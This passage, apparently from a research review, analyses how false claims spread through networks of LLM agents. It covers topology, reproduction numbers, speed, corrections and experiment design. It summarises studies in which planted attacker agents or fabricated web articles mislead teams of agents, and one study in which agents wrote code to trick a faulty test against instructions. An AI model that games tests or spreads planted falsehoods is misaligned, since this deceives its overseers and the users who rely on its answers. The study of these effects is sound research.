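The hub does three times as much damage as an agent in the fully linked network, although both send to five others. The hub's recipients hear from nobody else, while each recipient in the fully linked network also hears from four agents that started with the truth. Abedini and colleagues proved that their model produces this order in any network of three or more agents. If each exposure acted independently, the two positions would do equal damage in the first round, because neighbours without the misinformation would have no effect.

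### A star and a ring

Average degree doesn't reflect these differences in position. The ten-agent star described earlier has nine links, an average degree of 1.8 and a spectral radius ρ(A) of 3. A ten-agent ring has ten links and a slightly higher average degree of 2, but a spectral radius of only 2. If the expected number of contaminations per link (qτ) is 0.4, the reproduction number R is 1.2 for the star and 0.8 for the ring.

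A direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. The calculation assumes that each contaminated agent sends the claim once over each of its links, and that each exposure contaminates a clean recipient with probability 0.4.

| Network and seed | Average number of other agents contaminated |
|---|---|
| Star, seed at the hub | 3.6 |
| Star, seed at an outer agent | 1.7 |
| Ring, any seed | 1.3 |

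The star is worse even when the claim starts at its edge, because the claim has to be passed on successfully only once to reach the hub, which can then pass it to all eight remaining agents. In the ring, the claim reaches each further agent only if the agent before it passes it on.

The spectral radius can also misstate how far a claim will spread. In the star, a value of 3 includes messages that return from the outer agents to the hub, and these cause new contamination only if the hub has dropped the claim and become susceptible again. If the hub sent messages to the outer agents but never read their replies, no message could return, and ρ(A) and R would both be 0. The hub would still contaminate 3.6 agents on average. Researchers need both R and the out-degree of the seed, because R indicates whether a claim can keep itself going, while the out-degree indicates how much harm it can do in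 one step.

### More links with the same adoption probability

Niu and colleagues tested the effect of extra links on six agents, all copies of the language model grok-4.3. They arranged the agents in a ring, then added links until each had four neighbours, and finally linked every agent to every other. In each of 36 invented tasks with two possible answers, one agent started with the false answer and reported it to all its neighbours. Agents that adopted it reported it to theirs. The researchers stopped 24 tasks after the first step and let the other 12 run to the end.

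| Neighbours per agent | Average number of neighbours contaminated by the seed | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted | Reach in the 12 full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | one third | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | one third | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | one third | 0.333 |

The seed contaminated more neighbours only because it had more of them. This clearly demonstrates the effect of exposure, but the constant share of one third comes from the design. Every agent had a private source for the true answer, with a stated reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90. Reports of the false answer always had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the more reliable source and answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. Only two of the six agents, those at 0.74 and 0.78, could therefore adopt the false answer. The researchers rotated the reliabilities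 among the agents, so the average share of neighbours contaminated had to be one third.

The same rule explains why reach stopped rising. In the two denser networks, the claim eventually reached every agent that could adopt it, so more links could not spread it further. The claim spread less on the ring because resistant agents could block both routes out of the seed. The published averages are consistent with the two persuadable agents being neighbours on the ring. If they were, the claim stopped immediately in a third of the tasks, when the seed had a resistant neighbour on each side.

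Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled test of instruction-following, so it doesn't measure how readily grok-4.3 accepts falsehoods on its own. It also couldn't detect reinforcement, because each agent made only one decision, at its first exposure. The experiment does provide a useful check for other studies. If the share of exposed agents that adopt the claim stays constant as links increase, extra exposure is enough to explain the extra contamination. If that share changes, the added links are also affecting how agents judge the claim.

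### Exposure per link or per sender

In the grok-4.3 experiment, each new link brought an extra message. In the SEICS model, R rises with the number of links under this rule, but not if each sender has a fixed total of messages. For example, a sender limited to ten messages can send two to each of five recipients, but an average of only half a message to each of twenty.

The difference is large in the simulations of 32 agents by Niu and colleagues. With an adoption probability of two thirds and exposure per link held fixed, increasing the number of neighbours from 16 to 30 raised the share of runs with an outbreak from 27% to 58%. With exposure per sender held fixed, the share stayed between 16% and 28%. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about density because their agents distributed messages differently.

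A researcher can tell from the logs which rule applies by counting how many times each contaminated agent sent the claim and comparing that count with the agent's out-degree. If agents with 5 recipients each sent it 10 times and agents with 20 recipients each sent it 40 times, exposure is fixed per link. If agents in both groups each sent it 10 times, exposure is fixed per sender. Many systems will fall between these two cases. A single public post needs separate treatment because its exposures depend on how many agents read it.

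If readers also have a fixed budget, so that every agent reads the same number of messages, chosen equally from its neighbours, R does not depend on density for the same mathematical reason. Dhayalkar's simulations had a limit of this kind, since each agent heard from one neighbour per round. The results for sender and reader budgets both assume that all agents are equally likely to adopt the claim. Niu and colleagues point out that if density still changes R under a fixed sender budget, differences between agents are a likely reason.

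### Do denser networks spread more errors?

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 500 questions that a team of six GPT-3.5 agents had answered correctly, forced one agent to give a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer changed. They repeated this while removing links from a fully linked network until only a chain remained. Their index of how often one agent's error changed the final answer was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the fully linked network. The index gives less weight to agents with many links, so the difference in the number of changed answers was probably larger.

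Extra links also helped the truth spread. When the researchers gave one agent the right answer to questions the team had got wrong, the full network's index was 10.5% higher than the chain's. Overall accuracy was highest at a moderate density. Niu and colleagues show how too few links can reduce accuracy. If each agent is right 65% of the time and the agents' errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. In their example with an adoption probability of one third, R reaches 1 at 25 neighbours, so the usable range is 16 to 24.

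Other experiments had less simple results. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six GPT-4o-mini agents judge 153 factual statements while one of the six argued for wrong answers. This is a different team from the one that tested the 540 invented claims. The table gives the other five agents' accuracy on the first turn, before any messages, and on the tenth.

| Layout | Links | Agents the attacker sends to | First turn | Tenth turn |
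|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| Binary tree | 5 | 2 | 93.9% | 75.0% |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| Hub joined to a ring | 10 | 5 | 95.0% | 66.8% |
| All linked | 15 | 5 | 94.1% | 80.4% |

The paper concludes that highly connected networks are more vulnerable, but the fully linked network finished second best. The attacker's position explains the pattern better. The chain and the tree have the same number of links, but the attacker sat at the end of the chain and at the root of the tree. The worst result came from a layout the paper calls a star. Its published measurements match a hub whose five neighbours also form a ring, with the attacker at the hub. There, each of the other agents heard the attacker and two clean agents. With all agents linked, each heard the attacker and four clean ones. (The positions and link counts in the table follow from the paper's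 figures for centrality and efficiency.)

The results also depended on the type of question. On multi-step mathematics problems, the layouts scored within three percentage points of each other and the fully linked network scored highest, possibly because agents can check a calculation, so extra links bring them more corrections they can recognise as right.

*MESA* (2026) found the reverse of the simple density rule. When attacks corrupted a single communication channel in a customer-service task, about 35% succeeded in a chain and 10% in a dense mesh. Each agent held different facts, so a supervisor at the end of a chain had no other source for the altered information. When agents debated a question they could all see, attacks succeeded only about 7% of the time. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found the least spread in rings and the most in networks dominated by a few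 hubs, which were worse than fully linked ones. In *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), planted misinformation did substantial harm in a chain, a fully linked network and a layout that a planning agent chose.

These findings are compatible if a new link can give a false claim another route and also give the recipient another source to check the claim against. The extra route matters most when agents accept whatever they receive, while the extra source matters most when other agents know the truth and the recipient can use what they say. A link to a hub that holds the false claim adds only a route. Density alone therefore has no fixed effect on contamination. An experiment that changes the layout should keep the seed's out-degree constant or report it.

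### Clustering at equal degree

Two networks can also have the same degree for every agent and still differ in clustering. An agent's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. In the two joined triangles, A's coefficient is 1 because its only two neighbours are linked. C's neighbours, A, B and D, form three pairs, of which only A–B is linked, so C's coefficient is one third.

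In the clustering experiment by Banerjee and Moghaddas described earlier, the 30 agents averaged six neighbours each. In the clustered version, the agents were arranged in a circle, each linked to the three nearest on either side, which gives an average clustering coefficient of 0.60. Redrawing the links at random lowered it to 0.20. About 12% of agents began with the claim, and the experiment was run 100 times on each network type.

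| Model and claim | Mean reach, clustered | Mean reach, random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B, temperature | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, commute | 0.62 | 0.48 |

These figures are the share of all agents that ended up holding the claim, including the ones that started with it.

Reinforcement explains the difference. Suppose three agents in a row on the circle hold the claim. The next agent has all three among its six neighbours, so it is told that five of ten peers accept the claim. If it accepts, the agent after it also has three neighbours that hold the claim, and the claim can move round the circle with the same support at every step. In a random network, those three agents mostly have different neighbours. An agent linked to one of them typically has only one neighbour in six that holds the claim, which is rounded to two peers in ten. That may be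 too few to pass the steep part of the adoption curve.

If exposures acted independently, the claim would have reached more agents in the random network, so the experiment supports reinforcement. However, the gap of 24 percentage points is near the most that clustering could be expected to add, because the main comparison used a forecast of 36°C, chosen from the narrow range where a claim sometimes spreads and sometimes fails. A more plausible forecast would reach nearly all agents in either network, and a much less plausible one would reach few in either.

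### When a shared web connects everyone

Yu and colleagues tested a fully linked network, a binary tree and a network of two communities, and found that layout made little difference. For nine of the ten models, the share of claims accepted differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between layouts. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | All linked | Binary tree | Two communities |
|---|---|---|---|
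| Qwen3-32B | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.3% | 50.5% | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 38.9% | 33.7% |

The shared web is the obvious explanation. The layouts controlled who could message whom, but every agent searched the same collection of pages. In the exposure map, the fabricator could reach all five other agents in one step under every layout, like the hub of a star network.

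Tests on Qwen3-8B support this. Acceptance was 85.0% with web search alone and almost the same, 84.4%, when messages and memory were added. It was still 83.1% when only the fabricator could publish, so high acceptance did not depend on other agents republishing the claim. In a separate test, a single fabricated article among ten search results produced 88.1% acceptance, which left little room for further exposures to increase it.

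But all these tests used one small model in the fully linked network. They show that search was sufficient, but not that it hid an effect of layout. Testing that would require running all three layouts again with search turned off. With conversation and memory alone, Qwen3-8B accepted 29.8% of claims when all agents were linked. If search did hide an effect of layout, the tree and the two communities should give clearly different figures.

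Claude Opus 5 would be the most informative model to test this way, since its acceptance was 13.5 points higher when all agents were linked than when they were split into two communities. It may have given less weight to articles than most models did, and so depended more on its neighbours' messages. Claude Sonnet 5 is evidence against this explanation, because it accepted even fewer claims but its results barely changed with the network layout.

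## Measuring how fast the claim spreads

Two networks can end with the same share of contaminated agents but take very different times to reach it. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the network's layout hardly changed how many agents accepted a claim, but it seemed to change how quickly they accepted it. Speed matters most when a correction is coming, because agents that the claim reaches later may never accept it.

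### Four measures of speed

Suppose one agent in a network of 100 starts with a false claim, and a researcher counts the contaminated agents after every round.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated agents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 48 | 57 | 61 | 61 |

The *early growth rate*, r, is the slope of the natural logarithm of these counts against time. The logarithm rises by 0.69 per round up to round 4, so r is 0.69. The *doubling time* is ln 2 / r, or one round here. The *time to half of final reach* is five rounds, because 60 of the 99 initially clean agents end up contaminated and 30 of them are contaminated by round 5.

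These three measures describe the whole network. The fourth, an agent's *time of first acceptance*, is the first round in which that agent privately gives the false answer. It is the most useful for finding causes, because a researcher can compare it with the same agent's connections, literacy and exposures.

Measuring a growth rate requires several rounds of steady exponential growth, which small groups rarely provide. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) modelled how an error spreads through a team of agents. They found that the number of contaminated agents initially grows each round by a factor of about (1 − δ) + βρ(A), where β is the probability that one exposure succeeds, δ is the share of contaminated agents that drop the error each round, and ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the network's adjacency matrix. For teams in which all agents hear each other, they estimated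 β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With six such agents, ρ(A) is 5, so the factor is about 2.8 and no clean agents would remain after about two rounds.

In other layouts, the claim's reach never doubles at a steady rate. Along a one-way chain, the claim reaches at most one new agent per round, so going from two agents to four takes at least two rounds, and going from four to eight takes at least four. A single doubling time therefore can't describe spread along a chain, though the time to half of final reach can still be used.

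### Why the reproduction number does not give the speed

The reproduction number R is the number of agents each contaminated agent contaminates, however long that takes. As Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) point out in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, an R of 2 means that cases double with each generation, but R doesn't measure how long a generation lasts. That depends on the *generation interval*, the time between one agent's contamination and that of an agent it passes the claim to.

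If every generation interval has the same length T, then R = e^(rT), and the doubling time is T × ln 2 / ln R.

| R | Generation interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 4 | 12 hours | 6 hours |

A claim with an R of 4 can therefore spread more slowly than one with an R of 2.

How fast the claim spreads depends on how much the intervals vary, as well as on their average. Parag and colleagues give the growth rate in the simplest epidemic model, where some intervals are much shorter than others, as (R − 1) divided by the mean interval. With an R of 2 and a mean interval of six hours, the doubling time is 4.2 hours, compared with six hours if every interval were six hours. It is shorter because the agents that pass the claim on soonest drive the early growth.

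For AI agents, the interval also depends on how often they act. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates assistants whose users exchange files. Each assistant acts only when its user gives it a task, and the order of the tasks is fixed in advance. An assistant therefore can't pass anything on before its next writing task, however readily it accepted what it read.

### The race between the claim and the correction

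A simple model of growth in a limited population, the logistic curve, shows when speed changes who is contaminated. The number of contaminated agents at first doubles at a constant rate, then grows more slowly as clean agents run out. With one seed in 1,000 agents and a doubling time of D rounds, the share contaminated after t rounds is

2^(t/D) / (2^(t/D) + 999)

| Round | Doubling every round | Doubling every two rounds |
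|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 51% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 40 | 100% | 99.9% |

Without a correction, both claims eventually reach almost everyone, and the faster one only contaminates agents sooner. If a correction after round 10 stops all further acceptance, the faster claim will have contaminated about 51% of agents and the slower one about 3%, a difference of roughly 475 agents.

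The timing of the correction also matters much more for the faster claim. Sending it one round earlier would reduce the faster claim's share from 51% to 34%, but the slower claim's only from 3.1% to 2.2%. The outcome depends on the number of doublings before the correction arrives, so the slower claim would also reach 51% if its correction took twice as long, until round 20.

The claim and its correction also compete to reach each agent first. As in the SEICS model, the agent's risk of believing the claim depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If an agent accepts the claim at a rate of 0.2 per round, receives corrections at a rate of 0.1, and keeps whichever comes first, that risk is 67%. Doubling only the claim's rate raises it to 80%.

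Real corrections don't stop a claim immediately, and a late one may have more to undo. Xie and colleagues corrected an error at step 2, 4 or 6 of a team's work. By then, the team had produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of output containing the error, respectively. These figures measure how much output needed correcting, so they don't establish that later corrections worked less well. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026) cites earlier misinformation research in which later corrections could be less effective.

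Slow checking might also make beliefs unstable. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed a model in which each correction responds to the error an agent had several rounds earlier. If the corrections are too strong, they continue after the agent has reached the truth, and its belief overshoots by more each time. When neighbours have almost no influence, beliefs stay stable only if each correction is less than about 62% of the error from two rounds earlier, or about 45% if the delay is three rounds. It is unclear whether language models behave this way. In one exploratory experiment with numerical estimates, errors varied more at the longer delay in five of six models, but a separate test with 400 factual questions was inconclusive.

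### Half of the contamination within one round

The discussions Huang and colleagues ran left very little time for a correction. When three of the ten agents advocated the false answer, five of the six models reached half of their final contamination within one round. About 80% of the final contamination was in place by round 4 of 16, and it rarely reversed. With a single advocate, contamination started more slowly and ended lower in every model.

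The sixth model, GPT-OSS-120B, was the least contaminated after round 1, at 23%, but the most contaminated at the end, at 76%. It would have ranked as the safest of the six if the study had stopped after one round. HY3 had the lowest final level, at 31%. It must have been above 23% after round 1, so it had already completed about three-quarters of its spread. HY3 therefore reached half of its final level sooner than GPT-OSS-120B, even though it was much more resistant overall. Time to half of final reach is therefore informative only when reported with the final reach itself.

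The advocates started the spread, but the agents they converted seem to have continued it. With three advocates, a clean agent's chance of switching during a round was 9% when none of the other ordinary agents had switched and 66% when at least five had. Some of this difference may come from the questions, because a false answer that has already persuaded five agents is probably more convincing than one that has persuaded nobody.

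Huang and colleagues questioned agents only between rounds, so their data can't show how quickly contamination grew within the first round. By the end of that round, every agent had spoken once and all three advocates had made their case. An experiment to measure the start of the spread would need to question agents after every message.

The spread also levelled off early in Yu and colleagues' experiments. For Qwen3-8B, acceptance at round 5 was within half a percentage point of its round-10 level at all four levels of plausibility. The researchers introduced corrections in round 6, so they mostly had to reverse acceptance, and the experiment can't show how well earlier corrections would have prevented it.

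### Does layout change the speed?

Xie and colleagues tested six software frameworks for teams of agents and found that an error spread at clearly different speeds in different layouts. In chains, it advanced one step at a time. In stars, it spread suddenly once the hub accepted it. Where every agent received messages from every other, it spread through the team within three message steps. Every agent ended up contaminated in five of the six frameworks, so the speed of spread varied far more than the share of agents reached. But each layout used different frameworks, and their other features may also have affected the speed.

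Yu and colleagues kept the software the same and found that, surprisingly, claims finished spreading sooner in the network of two communities than in the fully linked one. For the Qwen models, this took an average of 3.73 rounds with two communities and 5.07 with full linking. The two-community layout was also the fastest in the other two model families they compared. They suggest that agents in the fully linked network receive more messages, and that conflicting messages delay acceptance.

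The paper's measure of speed also depends on whether agents change their minds. For each claim, it takes the latest round, from round 2 onwards, in which any agent moved from not accepting the claim to accepting it. If an agent accepts the claim in round 1, becomes uncertain in round 6 and accepts it again in round 7, the measure uses round 7 for that agent. If conflicting messages make agents waver more in the fully linked network, the measure would rise even if they first accepted the claim just as early.

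The measure also leaves out any claim that every agent accepts in round 1 and keeps accepting. Suppose researchers test an easy claim and a hard one in both networks:

| Network | Easy claim: last agent accepts | Hard claim: last agent accepts | Average by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully linked | Round 1 (left out) | Round 5 | 5.0 |
| Two communities | Round 2 | Round 5 | 3.5 |

The fully linked network seems slower, even though the easy claim spread sooner there and the hard claim took equally long in both networks. Something similar could have happened in the real experiment, because the fabricator messaged all five other agents directly in the fully linked network but not in the network with two communities. But all agents could find the fabricator's article in round 1, which would have reduced the difference. To find out which layout is faster, researchers would need to know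 when each agent first accepted the claim, including in round 1.

### Measuring spread on Moltbook

On a public platform, researchers can't question agents after every round, so they have to infer spread from posts. For *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from Moltbook's first 12 days. They used keywords to track mentions of 47 capabilities, which they grouped as benign (such as Python), dual-use (such as trading) and risky (such as software exploits). They counted a community as active when one of its agents mentioned a capability, and as inactive again when the discussion stopped.

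The researchers estimated the reproduction number for each type of capability as 1 / (1 − f). Among the 18,350 agents that mentioned any of the 47 capabilities, f is the share that mentioned one of that type. For dual-use capabilities, f was 71.7%, which gives 3.53, compared with 2.33 for benign capabilities and 1.26 for risky ones. The researchers acknowledge that the formula gives a value above 1 whenever any agent mentions a capability. These figures therefore can't show that mentions were spreading from agent to agent. Calculating f as a share of all 46,872 agents lowers the estimates to between 1.09 and 1.39.

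Mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours in all three groups, despite the large differences in R. The researchers could reconcile the two sets of figures by assuming generation intervals anywhere from 5 to 39 hours. Because that range is so wide, the agreement is weak support for either set. The site had also just opened, so some of the growth in mentions may reflect new agents joining.

A better test of spread compared the real timing of mentions with 1,000 random reshufflings of their dates. The timing of benign and dual-use mentions was unlikely to arise by chance, but the timing of risky mentions was consistent with chance (p = 0.993), so there is no evidence that it reflects spread between agents. Even the benign and dual-use patterns might not reflect spread, because agents with similar instructions could have taken up the same topics independently.

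Zerhoudi and colleagues say they measured awareness, and don't claim that agents adopted the capabilities. Awareness is even further from belief in a false claim. Their method counts a post that warns about an exploit the same as one that recommends it, and treats a whole community as active after a single mention. For a false claim, this method would give an upper limit on how quickly agents publicly endorsed it, provided the keywords caught every version.

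### Three common errors

Researchers can't know whether agents that are still clean when observation stops would have accepted the claim later. Suppose three of five agents first accept it in rounds 1, 2 and 3, and two are still clean after round 10. The average is 2 if the clean agents are left out and 5.2 if they are counted as accepting in round 10, and both figures are misleading. The median, round 3, is reliable because it doesn't depend on whether or when the last two agents would have accepted the claim. Researchers can also plot the share of agents still clean after each round, which in this example falls to 80%, 60% and 40% after rounds 1, 2 and 3.

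Survival analysis, a set of methods developed for studying time until death, can include agents that haven't accepted the claim without guessing when they would have. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) applied it to Moltbook. The study measured how long agents took to start using a phrase that others had posted, and recorded agents that never used it as not having adopted it by the end of the data. Each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of first use. The most receptive agents adopt a phrase early, so those that have seen it many times without adopting it are mostly the reluctant ones. The lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that repetition puts agents off. Repeating a phrase, which could be as short as two words, is also weak evidence of belief.

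Rounds of unequal length cause a second error. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), Moltbook changed its agents' check-in interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February 2026, during the period that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied. A doubling time of 12 hours would be three check-ins before the change and 24 after it. Dividing the log into four-hour rounds wouldn't work even for the earlier period, because Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found little sign that agents were active on a shared four-hour cycle. Researchers should record the actual time of each exposure and the number of turns each agent has had.

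The third error is to average only over contaminated agents. Eziz's study of replies on Moltbook shows how misleading this can be. Most comments never got a direct reply, but the replies that did come usually arrived within seconds, so the average reply time alone would suggest lively conversations.

The same can happen with false claims. Suppose one model accepts 10% of claims, always in round 1, and another accepts 90%, half of them in round 1 and half in round 3. The average time to acceptance is one round for the first model and two for the second, so the more resistant model seems to accept claims faster. But after round 1, the first model has accepted 10% of the claims and the second has accepted 45%.

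## Separating the effects of connections, literacy and speed

Suppose each of an agent's neighbours has a 30% chance of holding a false claim, and those that hold it send it once. If neighbours and exposures are independent, an agent with 10 neighbours that accepts one exposure in three has a 65% risk of contamination. An agent with 20 neighbours that accepts one in six has almost the same risk, 64%. The 10-neighbour agent's risk also stays at 65% if messages take half as long and a correction arrives after 30 minutes instead of an hour.

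Three measurements together can distinguish these cases. The table assumes that each contaminated neighbour sends its message at a random moment before the correction.

| Agent | Risk | Exposures per agent | Adoptions per exposure | Half of adoptions occur within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous (10 neighbours, q = 1/3) | 65% | 3 | 1 in 3 | 23 minutes |
| Well connected (20 neighbours, q = 1/6) | 64% | 6 | 1 in 6 | 23 minutes |
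| Credulous, on the fast network | 65% | 3 | 1 in 3 | 12 minutes |

An observer could not distinguish the credulous agent from the well-connected one by timing alone, or the two credulous agents by exposures alone. Greater speed leaves the risk unchanged here only because the correction also arrives faster. If the correction took a full hour on the fast network, each contaminated neighbour could send the claim twice, and the risk would rise to 84%.

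Adoptions per exposure should count only the exposures an agent receives while it is still clean. The credulous agents receive three on average, but only about two arrive before they accept the claim. Dividing adoptions by all three exposures would give an adoption probability of 22% instead of 33%. Scepticism and literacy both lower this probability, so a researcher still needs d′ from a separate test to measure literacy.

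### A factorial experiment

In existing networks, connections, literacy and speed often vary together. A factorial experiment separates them by testing every combination. One possible design uses 32 agents:

1. Build a network in which 16 agents have four neighbours and 16 have eight.
2. Choose two models, or two prompts for one model, with different d′ scores. Assign each at random to half of the agents in each group, so that eight agents have each combination of degree and literacy.
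3. Have contaminated agents send the claim over each link once an hour in half of the runs and twice an hour in the other half. Stop every run after the same number of hours.
4. Draw the seed at random for each run, and give it the same scripted message every time.
5. Run the network again with the two models swapped, so that every position holds both.
6. Repeat everything with new networks and new claims.

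The message rate has to be set per link, because if each sender had a fixed total, the rate on each link would fall as the sender's degree rose. Swapping the models between positions matters because positions with the same degree can differ in other ways, such as distance from the seed. Niu and colleagues took similar precautions in their grok-4.3 experiment by rotating the seed, the agents' reliabilities and the order of the layouts.

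Some runs should have no seed, to measure how often agents give the false answer on their own. Others could replace the claim with a neutral tracer, as Xie and colleagues did with a randomly generated codeword unrelated to the task. Because a codeword is neither true nor false, its spread reflects connections and message rate without any judgement of truth. For the same reason, it can serve as a comparison only for what agents repeat, not for what they believe.

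Researchers need to repeat runs of the whole network because agents in the same run influence each other. Suppose a claim reaches everyone in half of 20 runs and nobody in the other half. Each run has 31 agents besides the seed, and treating all 620 as independent would give a standard error of 2 percentage points for average reach. The correct standard error is about 11 points, because only the 20 runs are independent. Detecting a 20-point difference between the two message rates would then take about 100 runs at each rate. The effects of degree and literacy should need fewer runs, because each run includes agents of every degree and literacy level.

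Percentage points are a poor way to divide the risk among the three factors. An agent with 10 neighbours, an adoption probability of one in six, and 30% of its neighbours contaminated has a 40% risk. Doubling its neighbours raises the risk to 64%, then doubling its adoption probability raises it to 88%, and doubling the messages raises it to 97%. The last change adds the fewest percentage points, mainly because little risk was left to add. The quantity −log(1 − risk) avoids most of this problem because it roughly doubles each time, from 0.51 to 1.03, 2.11 and 3.65.

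The factors may also affect each other. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told a small Mistral model how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, the model did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. For sharing to become more likely than not, an agent with 20 contacts needed about 6 of them (30%) to have shared the post, while an agent with 152 needed about 15 (10%). This model therefore followed neither a fixed proportion nor a fixed number of contacts. The experiments of Banerjee and Moghaddas left open whether agents follow either rule.

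Researchers therefore can't assume that an adoption probability measured at one degree holds at another. In simulated networks of 1,000 agents, Baumann and Starnini predicted the spread well when they used the response measured at each agent's own degree. When they used a response averaged over degrees, their forecasts were wrong and usually overestimated the spread. The posts were opinions and the prompt told agents to maximise engagement, so the experiment measured willingness to share, not belief. The same problem could still arise with false claims, so the analysis of a factorial experiment should allow the effect of literacy to differ between degrees.

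### Testing for reinforcement

A regression can test whether exposures act independently. An agent that receives n independent exposures escapes contamination with probability (1 − q)^n, so its risk P satisfies −log(1 − P) = n × [−log(1 − q)]. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

log(−log(1 − P)) = log(n) + log(−log(1 − q))

The line has a slope of 1 when plotted against log(n), whatever the adoption probability q. A higher q raises the whole line, and more exposures (a higher n) move an agent along it. The line is steeper if each exposure is more persuasive than the one before.

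The following figures are illustrative. In the independent case, every exposure persuades a clean agent 10% of the time. In the reinforced case, the four exposures persuade it 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time.

| Exposures (n) | Independent: risk | Independent: log(−log(1 − P)) | Reinforced: risk | Reinforced: log(−log(1 − P)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −2.25 | 5% | −2.97 |
| 2 | 19% | −1.56 | 14.5% | −1.85 |
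| 3 | 27% | −1.15 | 32% | −0.97 |
| 4 | 34% | −0.86 | 59% | −0.12 |

From one exposure to four, log(n) rises by 1.39. The independent column rises by the same amount, for a slope of 1, while the reinforced column rises by 2.85, for a slope of about 2.

Risk rises with exposure whether or not exposures reinforce each other, so a rise alone isn't evidence of reinforcement. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) makes a similar point about people, who have more chances to see a post when more of their contacts are active. It also cites a country-scale randomised experiment in which people with several active peers adopted a behaviour more often than would be expected if each exposure acted independently.

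Cell biologists use the same equation. In *Non-genetic remodeling drives leukemia propagation and reveals actionable vulnerabilities*, researchers gave mice between 100 and a million leukaemia cells and recorded which mice developed the disease. They fixed the slope at 1, which assumes that each cell acts independently. *PRMT5 inhibition disrupts splicing and stemness in glioblastoma* tested that assumption on its own data. A study of AI agents should do the same before reporting a single value of q.

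The researcher should set the number of exposures in advance, as biologists set a dose. In a live network, counting an agent's exposures only until it accepts the claim would bias the slope downwards. Agents that accept early would stop adding to their counts, so the agents with the most exposures would be mostly the reluctant ones, as in Yee and Koh's study of phrases on Moltbook.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an experiment that controlled how many examples of cheating each agent could see, though it studied copied cheating rather than false claims. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to trick the test could pass it, and their instructions forbade such tricks. Before submitting, each agent could open a record of its teammates' work containing zero, one, two or three cheats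 labelled as accepted. The share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents that cheated was 17% with no cheats in the record, 58% with one and 68% with three.

After adjusting for the agents that cheated without seeing a cheat, the slope between seeing one cheat and seeing three is only about 0.3. If each exposure had acted independently, 89% of agents would have cheated after seeing three. GPT-4.1 also has a slope of about 0.3. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) calls this pattern negative reinforcement, where further exposures are less effective than the first. The pattern makes sense for cheating, because one working example shows an agent how to pass the test. Seeing a false claim doesn't teach an agent a method in this way, so the slope for false claims could be quite different.

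A slope below 1 can also come from differences between agents or tasks. Suppose half of the agents never accept a claim and the other half have a 50% chance of accepting it at each exposure. The overall risk of acceptance is 25% after one exposure and 47% after four, which gives a slope of about 0.6, even though exposures act independently. Similarly, agents may have rarely cheated on some of Vaid's problems, whatever they saw.

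Other differences make the slope too steep. St-Onge, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard (2023), in *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings*, showed that a simple contagion can look complex when researchers ignore differences between groups. A group where transmission is easy tends to have more infected members, so having many infected contacts is partly a sign of being in such a group. For example, suppose agents in a careful community accept 10% of exposures and receive one each, while those in a credulous community accept 30% and receive four each. Their risks of infection are 10% and 76%. Pooling the communities gives a slope of 1.9, although neither has reinforcement. Comparing agents within the same community or randomly assigning the number of exposures would avoid this error.

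### Confounders in observed networks

On a platform such as Moltbook, researchers can't assign models or links, and well-connected agents may run different models from less connected ones. Suppose 20% of every agent's neighbours are contaminated. Agents with 5 neighbours run a weak model that accepts 20% of exposures, and agents with 20 neighbours run a strong one that accepts 5%. Both groups have an 18% risk of contamination, so connections seem to make no difference. But the risk would be 56% for a weak model with 20 neighbours and 5% for a strong one with 5. If no such agents exist on the platform, researchers can't estimate either figure from the data, even with statistical adjustment, unless they assume a model of the spread.

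Similar agents may also form links with each other, which sociologists call homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and whose injuries then cause them to gain weight. An observer might wrongly conclude that one influenced the other. The paper also warns that shared surroundings can affect linked people at the same time. For AI agents, these surroundings could be a common owner, prompt or search index.

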